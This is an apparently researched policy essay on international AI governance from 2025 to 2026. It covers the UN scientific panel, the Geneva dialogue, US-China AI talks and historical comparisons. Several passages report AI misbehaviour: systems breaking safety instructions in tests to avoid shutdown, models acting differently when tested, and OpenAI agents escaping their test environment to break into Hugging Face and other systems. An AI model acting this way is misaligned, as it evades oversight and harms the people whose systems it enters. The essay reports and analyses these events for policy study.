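In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue in which governments would discuss AI. It adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States let the resolution pass, although that same morning it demanded a vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it.

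The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank.

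The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Her complaint, which resembled American complaints about WHO and the climate panel, was about who should assess AI. She did not argue that the dangers were small. Two of the AI panel's 40 members are listed under the United States and two under China.

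Supporters wanted different things from the panel. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain urged the members to decide how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the rules.

Governments had already disagreed about their own role in the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel through which they could give it some guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final resolution left the panel's working methods vague because governments could not agree on them, so the panel's officers had to write the rules.

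### What the panel reported in July 2026

The panel's members wrote their first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in about a month and a half and released it on 1 July 2026. The report describes both the benefits and the dangers of AI. For example, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but it has also mistranslated "intravenous antibiotics" in Tigrinya as "intravenous insecticides".

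The panel was more direct about extreme danger than the governments had been in Paris or New Delhi. It wrote that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Novices might use AI for cyberattacks or dangerous biology. Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and some systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

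Its strongest evidence was about hacking. In 2025, Mozilla engineers usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in the Firefox browser. In April 2026, with the help of advanced models, they fixed 423. Attackers could use the same ability to find and exploit bugs.

The evidence on jobs was mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel concluded that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, although the two studies may also have measured different things.

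The panel also said that most governments find it hard to judge any of this for themselves. Developers design most of the safety tests and choose what to share, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

The panel declined to recommend policies. A reporter asked the co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, why they had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make their work "very politicized" and damage their ability to provide evidence, according to the UN transcript of the *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. Ressa said leaving out recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

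The members did not keep strictly to this rule. They wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems and that autonomous AI agents are a change that "demands action". The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, wrote that the report urged governments to strengthen international cooperation. A government that dislikes regulation could fairly say the panel leaned towards it.

### Criticism of its independence

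A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the panel had asked for trust without earning it. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it has published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues said that this is not evidence of improper influence. One of the critics, Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

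Other facts make disclosure more pressing. Oweke counted four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. He also wrote that governments had not wanted the UN's digital technology office to serve as the panel's secretariat, because the office has its own policy interests, but according to Tucker and colleagues, the secretariat is located there.

They also objected that the panel had hidden its disagreements. The General Assembly had asked the panel to document where scientists differ, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Ministers therefore cannot tell how many members accepted the passage on loss of control.

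Ressa had given a partial answer at the launch, saying that forty scientists from 37 countries who have to agree "don't drift toward the most alarming claim" and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report states that members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over its content.

Ressa's answer is reasonable but incomplete. If scientists from rival countries all accept a finding, governments have more reason to believe it. But experts disagree most about how likely and how near the worst outcomes are, so governments learn least about those questions from a report limited to points of agreement. The safety report is more informative here because it lays out the range of opinion. Ressa also doesn't mention money or interests, which the panel could deal with fairly easily by publishing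 them.

Tucker and colleagues were less convincing when they criticised the panel for relying on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months comes largely from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR needs the companies' cooperation for some of its work, but it does not sell models. The panel could hardly have described the newest systems without such sources.

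### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Five days after the launch, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

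The summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks; the gaps in resources between countries; the protection of human rights, and of children in particular; and the need for governments, companies and others to work together.

None of the four mentions catastrophe or loss of control, although delegates had received the panel's warning days earlier and one of the four main sessions was on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This is not surprising, because governments had put capacity-building first in the consultation before the meeting. The co-chairs recorded what nearly everyone could accept, so their summary is a poor guide to what individual governments said.

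Several participants in the private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised were more hopeful, and thought the panel had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others thought the meeting was abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's members serve until 2029. The panel issued a short brief in September 2026 and will publish a fuller report before the New York meeting.

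### Agreements among scientists

Scientists had reached stronger agreements among themselves. Since October 2023, a small group of leading Chinese and Western researchers has met as the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they declared that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" and that the risks "could arrive at any time", as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports. They wanted governments to prepare for emergencies together, require developers to show that their systems are safe, and fund research on how to check each other's claims.

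In the Singapore Consensus of 2025, researchers from companies, universities and government institutes listed the technical problems that most need work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and keeping control of them after release. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 version, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It added a section on helping society withstand failures that are not prevented. Rivals can agree on such a list even if they disagree about how likely a disaster is, because safer methods help all of them and sharing those methods reveals few commercial secrets.

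The agreements are less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel, took part in the Dialogues and sat on the Singapore steering committee. Four similar conclusions from overlapping groups are weaker evidence than four from separate teams. But Haas would expect such overlap in an epistemic community, and the scientists who argued with Soviet colleagues about missile defence were also a small group that met repeatedly.

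### One assessment or several?

Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single assessment could do everything governments need. Including every country gives an assessment legitimacy but slows the work. Relying only on peer-reviewed research protects credibility but leaves out the newest evidence, which companies hold.

One proposal called for two reports. The UN would lead the slower one, which would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, with governments closely involved in the drafting, as they are at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Independent scientists would write the other every year, covering only the dangers of advanced AI, under a body such as the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes.

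The speed of AI progress is a strong reason for the second report. If the length of task that AI agents can manage doubles every four to seven months, it grows roughly three- to eightfold in a year. Over a six-year cycle like the climate panel's, even the slower rate would multiply it more than a thousandfold. The trend may not last that long, but a report that took six years would describe obsolete systems.

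The UN did almost the opposite of what the Carnegie paper recommended. It created a second group of independent scientists who report every year, and gave governments no part in approving the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a panel might dilute the treatment of AI risks and fail to gain the legitimacy that the UN can offer. The panel wrote plainly about catastrophe, so the first fear looks exaggerated. The second looks better founded because, although the vote of 117 to 2 gave the members a mandate, no government has accepted any part of their report.

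Bommasani proposed building consensus among researchers first, through NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference. He argued that existing reports gather evidence without trying to form a consensus, and that summits are too political to form one. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, and the conference already has systems for reviewing papers in public. It could begin with small trials, using the climate panel's practice of attaching standard terms to levels of confidence and recording dissent when researchers cannot agree.

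An assessment made through NeurIPS would show governments what a large part of the field believes, which a panel of 40 cannot. But many NeurIPS attendees work for AI companies, and the conference depends on the industry for much of its funding. Bommasani thinks the conference's rules on conflicts of interest can deal with this. A finance minister in Kenya or a general in Beijing, who would have had no part in the process, may be less sure. A conference could therefore do more for an assessment's credibility than for its legitimacy.

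### The evidence dilemma

All of these designs face what the 2025 edition of the safety report called the evidence dilemma. Governments that act before they have good evidence may choose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait, the evidence may come too late to act on.

The dilemma adds a third quantity to the earlier calculation about urgency, which compared the T years until the harm with the L years needed for a remedy. If researchers also need V years to prove the danger, waiting for proof is safe only if V + L is no more than T. If the harm is four years away, the proof takes two years and the remedy takes three, a government that waits for proof will be a year late.

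A government can escape this dilemma by shortening either V or L. The United Nations panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and most of its suggestions would shorten V, including harder tests, better methods for examining what happens inside a model, and common reporting of incidents after release. Governments can also shorten L by preparing a measure in advance and agreeing on the evidence that would bring it into force. If the government in the example did two of its three years of work while the research was still going on, it would finish a year early. The ministers in Seoul tried something like this when they planned their thresholds.

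Another weakness in the evidence on AI is that some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, according to the panel. A reassuring test result may therefore be false. Chemists studying ozone did not have this problem, because chlorine reacts the same way whether or not it is being measured.

Sceptics can reply that the dilemma justifies almost any restriction on any new technology, since nobody can prove that a future harm will not happen. That objection is fair when the dilemma is the only argument offered. A government still has to estimate how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what early action would cost. West Germany's controls on sulphur turned out to be affordable even though the forecasts for its forests were wrong. If forecasts of harm from AI also turned out to be wrong, a long halt to AI development would have cost far more than a law requiring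 companies to report incidents.

### Did any government change its mind?

There is little evidence that these texts changed a government's view. Britain set up an AI safety institute at the time of Bletchley, but its government had called the summit because it was already worried. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish plans for handling severe risks, and many later did. That usefully changed what companies disclosed, but it does not show that any minister came to see the danger differently.

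The United States is the clearest example of how stronger scientific evidence does not necessarily bring governments closer to agreement on AI risk. Between 2023 and 2026, the scientific reports grew longer and their evidence of dangerous abilities grew stronger. Over the same period, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, then refused to sign the Paris statement, withdrew from the safety report and voted against the UN panel. This change followed an election, and it is hard to attribute it to officials finding the evidence reassuring.

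The effect on China is harder to judge. Its government signed at Bletchley, nominated advisers to every edition of the safety report and later listed loss of control in a national security framework. Chinese scientists helped to write several of the international statements, so they may have spread the concern at home, as Soviet scientists perhaps did with missile defence. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a commentary praising the "high degree of scientific consensus" in the UN panel's report. But no public record shows that any of this persuaded a senior official, and Chinese experts had their own reasons to worry about the systems Chinese companies were building.

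The best evidence of influence is in how officials and experts talk. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought international forums were converging on a common list of AI risks, partly because of the safety report and the UN panel. A common list makes it easier to discuss biological weapons or cyberattacks, but a government can accept the list without considering any of the risks urgent.

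American policy shifted a little in June 2026, when Trump signed an order on frontier models. The timing suggests that something other than the assessments prompted it. He signed it a month before the UN panel reported and four months after the edition of the safety report that his government had declined to back. The order dealt mainly with hacking. That April, developers had withheld a new generation of models from the public because they were so good at finding flaws in software.

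## The AI incidents of 2026 and the talks between the United States and China

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was evaluating some AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company whose platform developers use to share AI models. *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that an agent also got into the account of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. In June an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website.

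The incidents were much smaller than a pandemic, but they were public and happened outside a laboratory. If a shock can bring governments closer together on AI, there should be some sign of it in what they said and did that autumn. But several governments had begun to talk, or to change course, before July, so a decision in September may look like a response to the breach without being one.

### Two ways to read the breach

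On 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the breach. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that three conditions researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control had now come together in a real system. The conditions are that an agent has a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), is capable enough to pursue it, and operates in surroundings that allow it to.

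The panel's default reading was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and safeguards had not kept up with what agents can do. It also offered a graver reading, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, today's safeguards might fail against agents that understand them and plan around them.

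Both explanations fit the facts, since the agents needed weak security as well as a reason to get past it. But they lead to different conclusions about urgency. If the problem was poor security, L, the time a remedy takes, may be a matter of months, and the companies can probably fix it themselves. If the problem is how developers train agents, nobody knows how long a remedy will take, because nobody yet has a reliable way to make an agent keep to its instructions. Two governments could therefore accept everything the panel reported and still disagree about whether they had to start now.

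The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. The breach was at most a partial case of loss of control, because people stopped it. One summer's events are limited evidence for the press release's claim that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", although the panel pointed out that researchers had observed misaligned goals before.

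It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as company management, because a local failure could spread across borders. The UN Security Council, which is responsible for collective security, met to discuss AI two days later.

### What governments said in New York

France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. "The dangers are real and imminent," Bengio told the members, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked governments to work together. Amodei wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Executives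 have an interest in such rules, which would also bind their competitors. Still, it is unusual for the head of a company whose product has just broken into another firm to tell the Security Council that companies like his should not be left to make such decisions.

Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, drew a different lesson. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said. His company had relied on a Chinese model for its defense because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A minister who heard only Delangue might conclude that safety restrictions had hindered the victim's defense.

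Governments also drew different lessons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said governments could not rely on technology companies to keep people safe, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight on development and security.

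The United States rejected global rules. Michael Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He thought international bodies should help countries build their own expertise by sharing good practice. The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes him as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." But he added that the Department of Justice would watch it closely.

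Australia had the clearest example of a domestic break-in. While the Council was meeting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated the government website in June and accessed both public and non-public files. West Germany changed its position on acid rain after finding damage in its own forests, so Australia would be a natural place to look for a similar change. Albanese named the company and the month, which governments don't always do after an intrusion, but this disclosure was not itself a change in policy.

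The EU's AI Act already required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The EU's main decision on AI that summer was to delay the rules on high-risk uses. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, before the breach, so the delay cannot have been a response to the breach and does not show that the EU took it lightly.

Each government that spoke at the Council found support for something it already wanted. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, China had said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", which is close to what Fu said three years later. Governments had done much the same with COVID-19, disagreeing about what it proved, but they had at least agreed that something terrible had happened, which they did not in 2026.

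### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had been talking about AI, on and off, for more than two years by then. They first met officially to discuss its risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

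That November President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The Americans gave up very little, because the Pentagon had already adopted the same rule as policy in 2022. But each government showed the other, and everyone else, that it was prepared to state the rule publicly.

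In 2026 trade officials took over the talks on AI. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to set up joint boards on trade and investment. On the weekend before the leaders' next meeting, in Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and He are close to their leaders and can get a decision quickly. But they presumably know much less than AI specialists about testing a model, and a dispute over tariffs can now delay talks on AI.

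Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups might help keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent described his hopes for the next round in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should have no illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders.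 The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had also reached an understanding about AI in war.

### Two accounts of the same agreements

The two governments have published separate accounts of these meetings. For September, the American wording comes from a White House fact sheet that The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The Chinese wording comes from the foreign ministry and from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). For Shenzhen, the table puts Bessent's remarks next to the official Chinese report.

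| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | No major military operation without a human involved | AI to remain under human control |

The names differ because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House announced that both countries had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead, but Chinese officials kept saying "AI". A Chinese spokesperson, quoted in Arabic in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, said Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected the Americans' choice of wording, without promising to use it.

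Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Trump uses it for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that Washington is more worried than Beijing about superhuman machines. The difference is fairly harmless for now because each side knows what the other means, but it could cause trouble if officials ever have to specify which systems an agreement covers.

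The discrepancy over Shenzhen matters more. Bessent gave CNBC two versions of the understanding, both of which appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the first, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general approved an air campaign and software then picked each target without asking anyone, that would satisfy the second version but break the first. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question and notes that the American government has not explained how much human involvement would be enough.

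According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi had said almost the same thing in Washington in September, when he spoke of keeping AI development "always under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's report mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and the Chinese account gives no sign that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen on anything new about war.

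The American public broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement. There are at least three possible explanations. Xi may have agreed in private and kept it out of the text to avoid constraining his armed forces. He may have stated his usual general principle, which Bessent took to include war. Or the governments may have a fuller, unpublished text. Bessent was in Shenzhen with Trump and is a first-hand witness, but he was also presenting the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements. As far as the public record shows, China has not contradicted him, and the phrase "human control" is broad enough to cover what he described.

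By this measure the 2024 statement was firmer, although much narrower, because both governments wrote it down and said the same thing. An understanding that only one side has announced, in an interview, may still reassure the two men who reached it. It is much less reassuring to a Chinese colonel or an American ally, who cannot tell what the other side thinks it has promised.

Even a written version would be hard to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Satellites could count missile launchers during the Cold War, but they cannot show whether an officer considered a computer's advice before approving it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI in order to decide faster than its adversaries.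 If commanders under the pressure of war came to rely on a machine's recommendations, as he warned they could, their only role would be to approve them.

### What an incident channel could do

The incident channel is more concrete, and it addresses a problem that the summer's events made easy to imagine. AI agents from an American company might, for example, get into the controls of a Chinese power station. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack.

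A telephone call would not be enough, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also ring up and call it an accident. Say that Chinese officials, before any call, put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40% and of an accident at 60%. (The numbers are invented.) Say also that after a real accident the Americans always call, and that after a deliberate attack they call and lie with probability q. Once the call comes, the chance that the attack was deliberate is:

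0.4q ÷ (0.4q + 0.6)

If an attacker would always lie, q is 1 and the answer is still 40%, so the Chinese have learned nothing from the call. If an attacker would lie only a quarter of the time, the answer falls to about 14%. The two governments can lower q by requiring the caller to disclose information that an attacker would want to keep secret, such as which system it was, how it got in and how to shut it out.

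The channel also depends on the caller knowing what has happened. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July and that it discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power station, the American government might have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week, or might have sincerely denied any American involvement. A channel between governments therefore needs domestic regulation that requires companies to report incidents quickly to their own government.

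Neither side has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would be on each end of the line. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify and what each government would have to tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That link was useful partly because both leaders already knew what they would be calling about.

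### After Shenzhen

The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the second dialogue for 27 November, again as part of the trade consultations. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a result.

Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the two countries, having agreed to talk about risk, should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices was a step in that direction. But a country can share its methods without requiring companies to follow them, and the American government's own scheme for testing frontier models is voluntary.

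Military contacts have progressed alongside the AI talks. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents is still unfinished, partly because American officials disagree among themselves about it. These talks concern ships and aircraft rather than AI, but officials like these would probably have to carry out any understanding about AI in military operations.

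On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the senior policy official at the Pentagon, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". He also insisted on a balance of power in Asia that favours the United States. The Korea Times reported his remarks in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), days before Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami.

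### Chips and the race

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. It could let a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume, because its suspension of the ban was about to expire, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* explains.

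The two governments' descriptions of these controls are hard to reconcile. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. On that view, limiting China's chips is a safety measure. China Daily's Chinese-language editorial of 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), called it a contradiction to promote cooperation on AI while restricting exports of technology to China. Each government can be sincere in saying that it fears AI, even if what it fears is largely the other country's AI.

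Neither government has offered to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", by which he evidently meant without new limits, and that this was "China's position also" (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). After the summit, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. The two remarks cannot both fully describe what China wants. Leaders have interpreted a rival's call for restraint in much the same way as the later remark before, as the Soviets did with the Baruch Plan of 1946.

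China calls for human control of AI and better rules, but it is also building its own supply of chips as fast as it can. Bessent noted that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced American chips they can buy under licence, and attributed this to China's efforts to make its own.

Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and that "we have to be careful". In the same speech he rejected any global attempt to control it. Trump and Xi may therefore agree that AI has dangers but hold quite different views of how large they are. They may agree more about urgency than they appear to, because neither has acted as though the danger were near enough to justify falling behind.

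American policy could also change again. Trump's Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections in November, and a new Congress meets in January. One Democratic member, Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause in the development of advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls as well. Chinese officials might then face a Congress more worried about AI and less willing to allow chip sales to China.

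### What had begun before July

Much of what governments did in the autumn had started before the breach. The UN panel warned in its first report, published on 1 July, that there were "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents would follow their instructions, as Rudaw reported. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments that month, "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). The breach was a vivid example of the danger the panel had already described.

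The Security Council had taken up AI even earlier, with meetings in 2023 and 2024 and another in September 2025. At the September meeting, Sierra Leone's foreign minister and several others asked the Council to ensure that armed forces did not use AI without human oversight, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. Together with the nuclear statement of 2024, these requests show that the idea behind the Shenzhen understanding had been circulating for at least two years. Trump issued his order on frontier models on 2 June, and China had listed loss of control in its security framework the year before.

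The incident channel is the development most likely to have resulted from the shock. Trump and Xi agreed on it about ten weeks after the breach, and it deals with events like the breach. The connection is still uncertain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* credits both the May and September summits with the agreement to improve communication on AI risks, so part of the plan may date from May. The leaders were also going to meet in September anyway, and both wanted results to announce.

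Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave a reason for the talks other than fear. He thought Trump's confidence that the United States was ahead gave him more freedom to approve talks about AI. If Chan is right, the talks might end if a Chinese model caught up with American ones. Chan also thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The breach most likely made an incident channel easier to propose and harder to refuse, much as the Cuban missile crisis helped a test ban that was already under discussion. The definitions that the two governments still have to write would be better evidence of whether they learned from the summer of 2026. They will have learned something if both list an agent escaping from a company's tests among the events they must report to each other, which neither had put in writing before.

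## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. It counts an agreement as binding only if it set specific limits or duties, which excludes the 1979 acid rain convention and the 1985 ozone convention. The dates for pandemics begin with COVID-19, although governments had rules on reporting outbreaks long before.

| Case | First warning | First joint assessment | First binding agreement | Last major state to change its view, and what moved it | Harm visible at home? | Cost of acting |
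|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests and missile defence | 1954, fallout from Bikini | 1958, Geneva experts | 1963 on tests, 1972 on missile defence | Soviet Union on missile defence, by 1972: the American programme, doubts about its own, a freeze on offensive launchers, perhaps scientists' arguments | Fallout yes, missile defence no | Low |
| Acid rain | 1967 | 1977, OECD | 1985 | Britain, 1986–88: research on lakes, pressure from neighbours | Yes in Scandinavia, feared in West Germany, little in Britain | Modest |
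| Ozone | 1974 | 1986 | 1987 | European Community, 1986–89: the joint assessment, then proof that CFCs were to blame | Not before the treaty | Low |
| Climate change | Before 1988 | 1990 | 1997 | Saudi Arabia on the cause, by 2021: stronger evidence, cheaper clean energy | Yes, unevenly | High |
| Pandemics | 2020 | 2021, reviews of the origin and the response | 2024, amended health regulations | None; the United States rejected the amendments | Yes, almost everywhere | Moderate |
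| AI summits and assessments | By 2023 | 2024, interim safety report | None on frontier AI | None; the United States moved away from the Bletchley view | A little, from 2026 | Low for reporting incidents, high for a halt |
| US-China talks on AI | 2024, first official meeting | None | None | Neither has clearly changed | Break-ins in the United States, none publicly known in China | High if it means falling behind |

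Deciding which state changed last takes some judgement. India and China joined the ozone treaty after the European Community had agreed to eliminate CFCs, but they are not in the table because they may never have come to see ozone loss as urgent.

In the four oldest cases, governments had a joint assessment before they had binding limits. The limits followed one year later for ozone, five for nuclear tests, seven for climate change and eight for acid rain. The delay had little to do with how certain the scientists were. Ozone scientists were relying on forecasts and could not yet explain the hole over Antarctica, while governments took eight years to agree to cut sulphur even though the OECD had already measured it crossing borders. Cost doesn't predict the delay very well either, since acid rain was cheaper to deal with than climate change but took a year longer.

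### Testing the four explanations

Shared science explains agreement best in the ozone case, because the deadlock over controls ended within months of the joint assessment. Climate change is the strongest evidence against this explanation, because three decades of better science convinced most governments of its cause but not of its urgency.

West Germany's reversal on acid rain is the best evidence that damage at home brings governments together. Most of the German trees survived, so the belief in damage changed the policy, rather than the damage itself. COVID-19 counts against this explanation, because people died of it in almost every country and governments still ended up worried about different things, including laboratories, vaccine supply and WHO. Perhaps damage at home brings governments together only when they also agree on what caused it. In 1982 most West Germans blamed sulphur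 from power stations, and engineers already knew how to remove it.

India and China are the clearest examples of a change in costs. They joined the ozone treaty within about two years of the decision to set up the Multilateral Fund, and no new discovery about harm to Indians or Chinese explains the timing. Their joining is evidence about why governments sign treaties, but not about what they believe. The American position on climate change is harder to explain this way. Solar power spread much faster than forecasters expected as it became cheap, yet the United States gave notice that it was leaving the climate convention. A country with a large oil and gas industry may still have reasons to resist, but an analyst can nearly always find some interest to fit a decision after the event, which makes an explanation based on costs hard to refute.

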